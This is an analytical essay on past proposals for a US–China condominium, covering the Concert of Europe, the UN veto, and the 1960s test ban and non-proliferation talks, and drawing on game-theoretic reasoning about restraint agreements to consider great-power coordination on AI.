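# Why past proposals for a US–China condominium stalled and what that implies for AI

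## What a condominium is and when two powers can run one

In international law, a condominium is a territory that two or more states hold jointly, each with equal rights over the whole and with no division into national zones. Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, this way from 1906 to 1980. Condominiums are rare, mainly because they become unworkable once the states sharing them fall out. Writers on world politics also use the word for joint control by two powers over matters that also concern other states. During the Cold War they meant the United States and the Soviet Union, but more recently they have often meant the United States and China. From the mid-2000s, the US–China version was called the "G2", a proposal that the two countries settle major world problems between themselves first. The proposal stalled but came back into discussion in 2025, and in September 2026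 the two governments agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI).

Whether two powers can run a condominium depends on what they are trying to do together and on what everyone else can do in response.

### Condominium, concert, hegemony and ordinary diplomacy

The usual starting point is *The Anarchical Society* (1977) by Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations. It describes the world's states as a society that has no government above it but shares rules and institutions, and it counts the great powers among those institutions. The ninth chapter, *The Great Powers and International Order*, gives them six roles. Three concern their relations with one another: they preserve the general balance of power, avoid or control crises, and limit wars. In the other three, they use their power over other states. A great power may exploit its preponderance in its own region,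 great powers may respect one another's spheres of influence, or they may act together in a "concert or condominium".

Commentators often blur the difference between a sphere of influence and a condominium. In a sphere of influence, one power gives the orders in a region and the others stay out. *Two Cheers for Yalta*, a National Interest article on whether a Sino-American condominium is a realistic option, cites the columnist Walter Lippmann as saying that the United States had never acknowledged a right of Cuba, Haiti or Panama to make alliances at odds with the rest of the region. In a condominium, both powers act on the same matters. The Australian scholar Coral Bell used the word more loosely, for an informal arrangement in which states tacitly accept each other's spheres to keep the balance of power. Yury Nadtochey's *A Condominium Without Commitments* applies that looser sense to the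 recent thaw between Washington and Moscow, where cooperation consists largely in "refraining from obstructing one another". Two powers that merely keep out of each other's way are coexisting, but they are not running anything jointly, and the stricter meaning is the useful one for AI.

A concert is a standing practice in which several great powers consult and settle disputes together. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, quotes the French historian Jean-Baptiste Duroselle, who defined the membership of the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe as "all of the major powers, and only the major powers". Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, counted only three concerts in all of history. Bull put concert and condominium under one heading, and referred readers to Carsten Holbraad's essay in the 1971 volume *Super powers and world order* for a fuller analysis of both terms. Still, the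 number of members matters, because a concert that works as Duroselle described excludes only weaker states, while a condominium may also exclude other great powers, which are far better able to object. The 1971 volume, for example, was about what Washington and Moscow might do together, and China was the outsider whose behaviour nobody could predict.

Hegemony needs only one power. Bull placed it between dominance and primacy, according to Wilson's (1999) review of *The Anarchical Society*. Dominance is the habitual use of force against lesser states without regard for their sovereignty. Primacy is a lead that needs no force or threats, such as that of the United States within NATO. A hegemon uses or threatens force, but not habitually, and Bull's example was the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. Political economists instead use the word for a single leading state that keeps the world economy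 open and stable, largely at its own expense.

In ordinary bilateral diplomacy, two states bargain over their own affairs, such as visas, prisoners or the tariffs on each other's goods. The boundary between this and a condominium is not sharp, because a tariff deal between two large economies affects the trade of many others. A fair test is whether the deal sets terms that other states have to live with. A telephone line between two capitals does not set such terms, but the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which the superpowers drafted, plainly did, because it bound other states to go without nuclear weapons.

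For Bull, great powers hold their position "by right" as well as by strength, because other states recognise it. *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, an essay on how well today's great powers manage world affairs, describes what each side gets from this arrangement. Great powers enjoy spheres of influence, privileged seats in international organisations and control of the diplomatic agenda. In return, they are expected to manage crises, show restraint in dealing with each other, and lead on common problems. An essay on the website E-International Relations argues that this bargain is weaker when the powers act as a directorate, because only the great powers themselves consent to it.

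Bull thought that great powers could not spell out the full extent of their special position, because doing so would provoke "more antagonism than the international order could support". Wilson finds this paradoxical, since admitting to inequality of power should do no harm if that inequality contributes to order. The paradox seems milder than that, because a small state can live with an inequality that nobody asks it to endorse. Once the two powers announce their joint leadership, the small state can refuse to accept it. If Bull is right, a condominium with a name and a summit provokes antagonism that a quiet one avoids.

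### Goods that two powers can supply

Many of the problems that people propose to hand to a condominium involve what economists call public goods. One person's use of such a good leaves no less for others, and typically nobody can be kept from using it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light serves every ship whether or not the shipowner paid for it. States can likewise benefit from public goods without paying for them, and no government above them can tax them to cover the cost.

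The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by whose effort they need. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a notice of his talk on the book, gives examples. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, and one state with a suitable rocket would have every reason to launch it even if no other state contributed. Eradicating polio takes everyone's effort, because the virus survives in whichever country does least. Barrett calls this a weakest-link good. Limiting climate change takes aggregate effort, because the result depends on the total of all countries' emissions. International time takes coordination, and once most states keep the same standard, a state that departs from it mainly inconveniences itself. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states provide the good by *not* doing something.

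For a pair of powers the important line runs between two sorts of deal. A provision agreement is a deal to supply something that two large states can deliver without others, and it resembles the asteroid. A restraint agreement is a deal not to do something, and it fails if outsiders do it instead, which gives it the fragility of polio eradication. (A pact that only stops the two from attacking each other does not have this weakness, since no outsider can break it for them.)

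Political economists long argued over why two powers should provide a good that others can enjoy without contributing. Hegemonic stability theory held that cooperation needs one dominant state to sponsor it and decays as that state declines. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the leading state provides the good and lets the rest ride free, while in the coercive version it makes them contribute. Snidal pointed out that both versions assume states cannot act collectively without a hegemon. Without that assumption, a small group may supply a public good despite free riders, provided that its members gain more than they contribute even when nobody else contributes.

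Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but they called his defence of the claim ill-founded and built a different model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how the leading economies manage crises, adds a condition. It allows that a few powerful states with worldwide interests can act as a "group hegemon", but only if some institutional arrangement also shapes their behaviour.

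### An invented example

Suppose two powers consider a joint economic stimulus, a burst of public spending that raises demand at home and abroad. In this made-up example, the stimulus costs 10 in total and brings each power 7. If they split the bill, each pays 5 and gains 2. Neither would do it alone, since it would spend 10 to get 7. Other countries sell more exports and pay nothing. The two powers may resent this, but each is still better off than with no stimulus.

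They still have to trust each other. Suppose that half a stimulus brings half the benefit, 3.5 to each. A power that spends nothing while its partner spends 5 then gains 3.5, more than the 2 it would get by paying its share, and its partner loses 1.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating but both end up worse off than if both had paid. In a single round of that game, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good" (Barrett 1999). But governments meet more than once. If each would stop spending for good as soon as the other cheated, a cheater would gain 3.5 once and give up 2 in every later round. Paying is then better for any government that values the next round's gains at more than about 43% of this round's. Having only two powers also helps, because each can see at once who failed to pay.

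Now let the same two powers agree not to build some new technology. The restraint is worth 5 to each, in money saved and danger avoided. If an outsider builds the technology anyway and overtakes them, each loses 8. Write *p* for the probability that this happens. The agreement's expected value to each power, compared with no agreement, is

5 − 8*p*

which is positive only while *p* is below 5/8, or 62.5%. At a 20% chance the deal is worth 3.4 to each. At 50% it is worth 1. At 70% it is worth −0.6, and both do better to carry on building, even if they trust each other completely.

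So the value of restraint depends on a number that the outsiders largely control, and a few capable ones are enough to ruin it. Suppose that each outsider independently has a 30% chance of overtaking the two. With two such outsiders *p* is 51% and the agreement still pays. A third raises *p* to about 66% and sinks it. It would take ten outsiders with a 10% chance apiece to do the same damage. (Independence is a generous assumption. Outsiders who all need the same machine from the same supplier will tend to succeed or fail together.)

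This can give the outsiders bargaining power. If *p* is 70% and they offer to hold back enough to lower it to 30%, the agreement becomes worth 2.6 to each of the two powers, so the outsiders can ask for a total of up to 5.2 from the two powers in return. In the stimulus case the outsiders have no bargaining power, because the two powers will go ahead regardless.

The two powers could also use trade threats against holdouts, states that refuse to join an agreement and keep their freedom to act against it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, examined whether states can discourage free riding by tying trade to the supply of a public good, since cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding. In their simple theory, the link at best produces a coordination game, in which each state's best move depends on what it expects the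 others to do. A trade threat is therefore most credible when enough other states are expected to go along, and two powers facing many resentful third states cannot count on that.

The example leaves out a lot. It gives both powers the same stakes, though a country with a long lead has more to lose if another country catches up. It also assumes they agree on *p*. If one government puts the chance at 50% and the other at 70%, only one will sign, even if both are arguing in good faith.

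### What AI adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build most of them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it comes from advanced chips. Making these chips depends on chokepoints, which are supplies that one or a few states can withhold, such as chipmaking machines. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

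Compute and open weights have opposite effects on *p*. Chips are physical and scarce, so states that control the supply can slow an outsider down. Published weights are files that anyone can copy, and no government can recall them. An outsider who starts with a strong open-weight model has much less catching up to do than one who starts with nothing. A US–China agreement to hold back frontier models would therefore depend partly on which weights companies in the two countries had already published.

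Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* reviews critics who attacked hegemonic stability theory for treating free trade as a public good, when states can shut one another out of their markets. Access to chips and the best models is excludable in the same way, so the two powers can offer it as a reward for joining or deny it as a punishment for staying out. Any third state that controls a chokepoint can do the same.

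### Questions for each case

Four questions bring out what matters in any two-power arrangement, whether the subject is warheads, banks or AI.

1. What did the two powers want from each other?
2. Which states did they leave out?
3. What could those states withhold, or do on their own?
4. What did opponents at home demand?

The first condition does not require the two powers to want the same things, but each must want something from the other. A power that can get what it wants without its partner has little reason to keep a burdensome bargain. Nadtochey notes that American superiority over Russia is so large that long-time sceptics doubt whether Moscow can claim a dialogue of equals.

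Among the states left out of a condominium, allies are often harder to handle than rivals, because they have claims on one of the two powers and can press them. AI also makes middle powers especially important. These are advanced economies, other than the United States and China, that have significant influence without being great powers.

Outsiders' options range from withholding money or a critical supply to building what the two powers have forbidden. They can also play the two against each other, at least until the two cooperate. In 1990 The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'Condo' on the Gulf* argued for a condominium on roughly these grounds. Its members would restrict the flow of military technology to everybody else and change the leverage that small powers got from siding with one superpower or the other. A small power might therefore prefer that the superpowers remain rivals. Larger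 powers may ask to join. Nadtochey expects that Xi Jinping would demand a place for China in any US–Russian condominium, as an equal if not a privileged partner.

Opposition at home can also reduce what a leader gains from an agreement. Nadtochey observes that in Russia those who dislike a thaw would mostly accept it, while in the United States calls for a harder line have grown in a Congress that the president's own party controls. Suppose that domestic opposition reduces each leader's gain from signing by 2 in the invented example. The stimulus, previously worth 2 to each power, is then worth nothing. The restraint agreement is worth 3 − 8*p*, so it is worth signing only while *p*, the chance of an outsider overtaking the two, stays below 37.5%.

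## Great-power concerts and the states they left out

The first lasting concert formed in Europe after Napoleon's defeat, and people who propose a new one still use it as their model. With five members it was too large to be a condominium, but its members had to agree, as two powers would, on how far their authority over other states extended, and within six years they could not.

### Europe after Napoleon

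The Congress of Vienna opened in autumn 1814 with delegates from nearly every state in Europe. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had already agreed to settle the main territorial questions among themselves. Talleyrand, the foreign minister of defeated France, protested on behalf of the smaller states. He spoke up for them less after the four powers admitted France to their inner committee in January 1815.

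Another committee tried to formalize the hierarchy by sorting the states into three classes, which would have fixed the precedence of their diplomats, but the delegates could not agree on the scheme and dropped it. They ranked ambassadors by date of arrival instead, a rule that diplomats still follow. This gave the smaller states equality in ceremony, but the large ones still decided the borders. Prussia took much of Saxony, the king of Sardinia got the old republic of Genoa, and the Dutch king got the Belgian provinces.

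In November 1815 the four victors promised to hold regular meetings. At the first, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, they ended the military occupation of France and admitted it as a fifth member, while secretly renewing their alliance against it. They also agreed to meet about another state's affairs only at that state's request, and to let it take part. On paper, this was the best protection the Concert gave small states.

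The allies' unity did not last long. In 1820 Spanish officers forced a constitution on their king, and Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted the allies to intervene. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, replied in a State Paper that May. He argued that the allies had united to contain France and uphold the territorial settlement, and had never intended "an Union for the Government of the World". In July revolution reached Naples. Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau in Austrian Silesia, where Britain and France sent only observers, and the three signed a protocol on 19 November. Under it, any state that changed its government by revolution, and so threatened others, would lose its place in the alliance, and the powers would bring it back by force if necessary.

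Castlereagh rejected the principle but did not stop the operation. Haass and Kupchan (2021), in *The New Concert of Powers*, recount that he assented to Austria's plans for Naples on condition that Austria sought no territory. The congress moved to Laibach, now Ljubljana, and invited the king of Naples but not the constitutional government. There the king disowned the constitution he had sworn to uphold, and Austrian troops then restored his absolute rule. The powers had technically kept the 1818 promise by choosing who spoke for Naples.

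Standing aside became the normal way for a great power to disagree. Britain did it again when France invaded Spain in 1823, and France did it in 1839 and 1840 when the others intervened against Egypt. Haass and Kupchan present this habit as preserving the solidarity of the great powers. But it left weaker states unprotected, since a great power that thought an intervention wrong would not prevent it.

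The Concert was at its most effective on the Belgian question. Belgium rebelled against the Dutch king in August 1830, and Europe's five great powers convened a conference in London that November. Within weeks they recognised Belgian independence, and they then required the new state to remain permanently neutral under their joint guarantee. The Dutch king invaded Belgium in August 1831 and withdrew when a French army marched against him. The powers then rewrote the terms in his favour, but he did not sign until 1839. By then Belgium had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that it had governed for years. In return it had the powers' guarantee, which held until Germany invaded in 1914.

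Historians disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Some date its end to the 1820s and others to 1914. New Statesman (2021) credits it with three mostly peaceful decades, and Project Syndicate's *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, by Haass and Kupchan, credits it with half a century of peace. Britain and France went to war with Russia in Crimea in 1854, so peace among the members lasted closer to 39 years. Al Majalla's *How a World Order Ends*, by Haass, treats that war as evidence that the goodwill behind the Concert had already gone.

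Haass and Kupchan blame the Concert's breakdown on the nationalism that the revolutions of 1848 released. They also point out that the Concert had worked because its members were broadly content with the borders of 1815, and from the 1850s some were not. Prussia wanted to unite Germany, and fought Austria and then France to do it. Piedmont-Sardinia, a small state, also exploited the split. It sent troops to Crimea, which earned it a seat at the peace congress of 1856, and three years later it fought Austria alongside France. So a third state that could not break the Concert could still profit once one great power wanted its help against another.

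### The Four Policemen and the veto

From 1942 Franklin Roosevelt spoke of a blunter arrangement, in which "Four Policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, would each keep order in their own part of the world while other countries disarmed. Disarmament would have solved the main problem of a restraint agreement, because outsiders without weapons cannot undermine it. It would also have left the rest of the world entirely dependent on the good behaviour of four governments. In October 1943 the four made a more generous promise of an organisation based on the equality of sovereign states and open to all "peace-loving" ones.

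Officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the plan for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. Every member would sit in a General Assembly. A smaller Security Council would have power over war and peace, with permanent seats for the four and, in due course, France. The drafters could not agree on how the Council would vote, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945. Each permanent member could veto any decision that was not procedural, but had to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes.

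Fifty states met in San Francisco in April to turn the draft into a charter. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, became the leading critic of the veto. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Founding of the UN*, Evatt thought that the draft concentrated power in too few hands and would discourage small countries from taking part. Australia wanted to limit the veto rather than abolish it. Its aims, as listed by its Department of External Affairs (1945), were to confine the veto to enforcement, keeping it out of the peaceful settlement of disputes, and to stop any single great power from blocking amendments to the charter.

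Even the scope of the veto was unclear. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, describes how New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments which decisions it covered. Only the British delegate answered, with a personal opinion that the veto would not block an inquiry into a dispute. The Soviet Union wanted the veto to cover even the decision to discuss a dispute. Stalin gave way in early June after a direct American appeal, and the sponsors then stated jointly that no single member could prevent discussion. The smaller states gained from this, but largely because the great powers had disagreed.

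Evatt expected to lose the rest. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and in *Evatt to Chifley* he predicted that most countries would give way "under great pressure" and trust that the rule could be improved later. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of the committee to show the delegates what defeating the veto would mean. Two years later, The Harvard Crimson's *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous* (1947) reported that Evatt was still complaining of "hatchet-men" around the committees.

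In June, the committee voted on the Australian amendment, which would have exempted conciliation from the veto. Evatt (1945) reported the result in a second cable, *Evatt to Chifley*.

| Vote on the Australian amendment | States |
|---|---|
| For | 10 |
| Against | 20 |
| Abstained | 15 |
| Absent | 5 |

New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba were among the supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although Evatt counted them as sympathetic. He called the vote "remarkable evidence" that the conference agreed with Australia, and in *Evatt to Makin* he later maintained that the amendment would have passed if the great powers had not made clear that they would refuse to sign. The figures make this possible but not obvious. If every abstainer had voted with Australia, the result would have been 25 to 20, and five of the twenty opponents would still have had to change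 sides to reach two-thirds.

Smaller states won some concessions in return for accepting the veto. The Assembly gained the right to discuss anything within the scope of the charter, and Latin American governments secured a clause protecting collective self-defence, which let them keep their regional pact. The charter also provided for a conference to review its terms, but that conference has never been held. Evatt thought that the small nations' work in making the text more democratic was perhaps the most important achievement at San Francisco, while the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* concludes that they mostly failed. Both judgements are fair, because every state gained a voice in the Assembly but the five permanent members kept their veto in the Council.

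The UN Charter gave the great powers a permanent veto and everyone else a seat, a vote in the General Assembly and a promise of equal sovereignty. Small states accepted this trade because they had little to bargain with. If Cuba had refused to sign, the organisation would still have been useful to the Soviet Union, but Cuba would have gained much less from one that the Soviet Union had not joined. The United States also needed the approval of its Senate, which had kept it out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The veto reassured senators that the new body could not order the country into war, and they approved the charter by 89 votes to 2.

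The veto also let a dissenting great power stop the others from acting, whereas in the Concert it had stood aside while they went ahead. This gave a small state with a great-power patron more protection than Naples had, but a small state in a dispute with a great power could get no help from the Council.

### Proposals for a new concert

American foreign-policy experts now treat the concert as one of four main ways to organise cooperation. Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) lists it alongside the UN's universal membership, clubs of democracies and ad hoc coalitions. The concert's best-known advocates are Haass and Kupchan. Haass was president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, when the 2021 essay appeared, and Kupchan is a professor at Georgetown University.

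The proposed concert would bring together six powers (the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and the European Union) that had about 70% of the world's output and military spending between them. Ambassadors of the highest rank would be based permanently at a headquarters outside all six. Four regional bodies, for Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia and the Americas, would keep delegations there and join meetings that concerned their regions. There would be no vetoes, formal votes or binding agreements. Members would consult, try to reach consensus and leave the UN or another existing body to carry out what they agreed. The agenda would include rules for new technologies such as artificial intelligence.

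Haass and Kupchan considered a US–China condominium and rejected it. They argued that much of the world would lie outside the two countries' reach, that the two would need other states' support even where they agreed, and that it was unsafe to make global stability depend on their cooperation. They also feared that the two would end up dividing the world into spheres of influence, which would tempt strong states to expand and drive their neighbours to arm. They conceded that their own plan reinforced hierarchy, but defended this as necessary to get anything done.

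Stewart Patrick, a colleague of Haass at the Council, called the mechanism anachronistic in *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* and thought it might cause more problems than it solved. The American Spectator's *Now Is Not the Time to Give In to Globalism* criticized the proposal from the right and noted that the new body would be much more formal than the original. That point is fair, since Haass and Kupchan praise informality and then ask for a secretariat.

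The most important dispute is over what members must have in common. A reply on Aspenia Online held that a concert requires a basic ideological consensus and the renunciation of territorial expansion. Haass and Kupchan thought that members could disagree about domestic government, as liberalising Britain and France had once worked with three absolute monarchies. The events of 1820 partly contradict them, because the Concert first split over that question, but the split did not lead to war for more than thirty years. They had less room to disagree with the reply about expansion, because they assumed that no member was bent on conquest and wrote that an aggressor who routinely threatened the others would face expulsion. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eleven months after their essay appeared.

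Kupchan has since loosened the design. In the Georgetown University interview *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he describes a more regional world with several informal steering groups instead of one.

In December 2025, Defense One's *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) described an unpublished version of the Trump administration's National Security Strategy, which its reporter had reviewed. That version proposed a concert called the "Core 5", made up of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. The five would hold regular summits on set themes, starting with Middle East security and relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. The White House said that no version existed except the published one.

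Politico followed with a report that other outlets repeated, some under headlines that overstated the evidence by describing a plan in progress. RBC-Ukraine's *Trump team weighs forming 5-nation group with Russia to replace G7* (2025) quotes Politico's source, a White House official from Trump's first term, as recalling that "nothing around a C5 or C7 was discussed", although officials did talk about existing bodies being inadequate. The reporting establishes that someone wrote the idea into a document that Defense One saw, but it doesn't identify the author. There is no sign that the administration put the idea to the other four governments.

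The proposed membership is the Haass and Kupchan list without the European Union. The Next Move's *Great Powers, Bad Math* notes that Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Canada, all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, would lose their place. According to Defense One, the document proposing this group also proposed pulling Austria, Hungary, Italy and Poland away from the EU.

A smaller group did meet on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held a summit in Shenzhen and issued a declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised more refined fuel for all nations, a dialogue on nuclear risks and reform of the UN, and warned international courts to respect the immunity of state officials. Putin admitted that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply, according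 to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Excluded governments objected anyway. Ukraine's European allies met in Berlin the same day, where the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", according to Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Shenzhen* (2026) criticized the three for not supporting a permanent Security Council seat for India. The US Senate Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, called the summit a betrayal.

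Ryan (2026), in *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform*, argues that the other members should have a say in UN reform, and the 1945 charter gives them the means. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any amendment. Britain or France could block one alone, and so could any 65 of the other states by declining to ratify.

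## The test ban and the non-proliferation treaty, 1963–1970

Because of the veto, the Security Council could do little about disputes between Washington and Moscow, so in the 1960s the two governments wrote their rules on nuclear weapons elsewhere. For both the 1963 test ban and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, they settled a text among a few governments and then invited all others to sign it. The test ban set the same limits for all its parties, but the non-proliferation treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to forgo them.

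### The test ban and the states that refused it

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963, after ten days of talks. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allows underground tests because Moscow and Washington could not agree on inspections. Moscow had offered three a year on its territory, and Washington wanted at least seven. More than 100 states signed within months. India was among the first, and its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in 1954.

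The two superpowers gave up little under the ban, because they had already exploded about 500 devices between them and could continue testing underground. The US military chiefs still disliked the idea, and President Kennedy won them round by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more tests after the ban than before it.

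France had been testing nuclear weapons since 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. Kennedy offered to discuss technical help that would let France do without atmospheric tests, but President de Gaulle refused. He thought a partial ban changed little while the superpowers kept their arsenals, and he would not give up a French arsenal. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

China did not yet have a bomb. On 31 July 1963 its government proposed that the heads of all the world's governments meet to ban and destroy nuclear weapons completely (Peking Review, 1963). When China tested its first device on 16 October 1964, its statement called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" that protected the monopoly of three powers (Wilson Center, 1964, in translation). China had made a more specific accusation during the Moscow talks, when its official news agency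 charged that Washington was wooing Moscow to stop China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the New Zealand Press Association. American records later confirmed the charge.

### Sounding out Moscow about China's bomb

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, traced the episode through declassified American documents. In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. The next day his adviser W. Averell Harriman suggested an understanding with Moscow about Germany and China, the two countries that most worried the two governments. Harriman thought that with a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement in place, the superpowers could together compel China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

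In April the military chiefs sent back a long list of ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda to blockade, air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought that using force alone was unrealistic for the United States, but that with Soviet cooperation an air strike might make China submit quickly instead of starting a wider war.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in May. Dobrynin would talk only about the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a say in their use. Kennedy wondered aloud in a meeting whether to give up the force as part of a non-proliferation agreement. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. The obvious concession to offer for Soviet help against China would therefore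 have broken a promise to West Germany, an ally that was not part of the talks.

Harriman went to Moscow in July to finish the test ban. Kennedy told him to say that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all", and to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against such a force or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss the idea. He said having the bomb would make China "more restrained", and that he could not isolate Beijing while France stayed outside the ban. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks with the Soviet party, and the quarrel had already dismayed some of Khrushchev's colleagues. Burr and Richelson judge that he could not have risked plotting against another communist state.

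He did want to use the treaty against China in another way. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (July 1963), Harriman offered "a logical theory" that Khrushchev would get as many states as possible to join, leaving China alone on a subject that mattered greatly to poorer countries, whose support both communist powers were seeking. The foreign editor of *Pravda* had told Harriman much the same, emphasizing pressure from African governments. The theory would explain why Khrushchev cared so much about French membership. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he eventually let the treaty go ahead without France once Harriman agreed that it was important for France to join later.

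Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Bundy later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and some scholars think the president had no particular operation in mind when he wrote to Harriman. Burr and Richelson make the stronger case about planning, since the chiefs completed a plan for air attacks that December. The plan needed so many flights that the chiefs suggested considering a nuclear strike instead. Kennedy's intent is harder to establish.

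Taiwan was more eager. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, asked for American transport and technical help to land commandos at China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in a 1963 paper that a Chinese bomb would unsettle China's neighbours but would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach the United States. By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers preferred to let the test happen rather than attack without provocation, although they agreed to approach Moscow again. Bundy did so on 25 September, and Dobrynin replied that Chinese weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its bomb three weeks later.

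In 1963, Washington tried to interest Moscow in jointly policing China, but Moscow refused even though it was openly quarrelling with Beijing. Each wanted something the other could not deliver. Washington could not bring France into the treaty, as Khrushchev wanted, and by then Moscow could not control Beijing either.

### One draft from two chairmen

At the UN, Ireland promoted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons before the superpowers took up the idea, and the General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in 1961. A committee of eighteen states, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the details in Geneva. France never took its seat, and China had none. West Germany and Japan also had no seats, so they had to press their objections mainly through Washington.

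The American and Soviet chairmen began with rival drafts in 1965. The American draft left room for an allied nuclear force, which the Soviet draft ruled out. President Johnson had already stopped pushing for the multilateral force, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had privately agreed on the central promises. Nuclear states would not transfer their weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which ended any prospect of a jointly owned fleet, and non-nuclear states would not make or acquire them. Washington told its allies that it could still station American warheads in Europe under American control, and that a future federal Europe could inherit British or French weapons. Moscow saw these interpretations and did not contest them.

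The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained publicly in February 1967 of nuclear "complicity" between the superpowers. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry. Bonn had already renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, so it feared a weaker position inside the alliance and foreign inspectors in its civilian nuclear plants, who might learn industrial secrets. Japan shared the worry about inspectors and did not want stricter inspection than its European competitors would get. Italy objected to giving up its freedom permanently and proposed that the treaty run for a fixed term.

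On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen submitted separate but identical drafts. They left Article III, on inspection, blank because the Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect everyone, while the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, wanted to keep inspecting themselves. The draft of 18 January 1968 filled in the article by letting states make inspection agreements with the IAEA as a group. Johnson had also promised in December to open American civilian plants to the agency, so that German and Japanese firms would not be the only ones inconvenienced.

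India had a more fundamental objection, that the treaty was unequal. Its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, said in Geneva that India would not accept "atomic apartheid" in peaceful technology. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop building up their arsenals while other countries gave up the chance to build any, and it wanted the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering. India had signed the test ban, which applied equally to all, without this complaint. But it had lost a border war to China in 1962, and Article IX now defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, which included China and permanently excluded India.

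India also asked about protection. The three sponsors responded in June 1968 with Security Council Resolution 255, which welcomed their intention to aid any non-nuclear party to the treaty that came under nuclear attack. India abstained, and it had reason to, since any permanent member could veto help through the Council. In 1971 the communist government in Beijing took over China's permanent seat and gained that veto.

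A joint text of 11 March underwent further changes in New York before the General Assembly approved the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France abstained but said it would behave as if it had joined. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July and came into force on 5 March 1970.

### What the outsiders won

The superpowers refused to discuss the basic division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, but they made concessions on much else.

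Article IV recognises the right of every party to peaceful nuclear energy. The 1967 draft did little more. Mexico wanted the advanced countries to accept a duty to help, and the final version commits parties to the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment and knowledge. The article sets no amounts, so a supplier can always argue about what is possible.

Disarmament appeared only in the preamble of the 1967 draft. Mexico proposed a binding article with a list of steps, including an end to all tests and to the manufacture of weapons. The co-chairmen accepted the article but dropped the list. Article VI therefore obliges parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race. Sweden added the words "at an early date" to this obligation. The article was the outsiders' main gain in principle, but they could not enforce it because it has no deadline.

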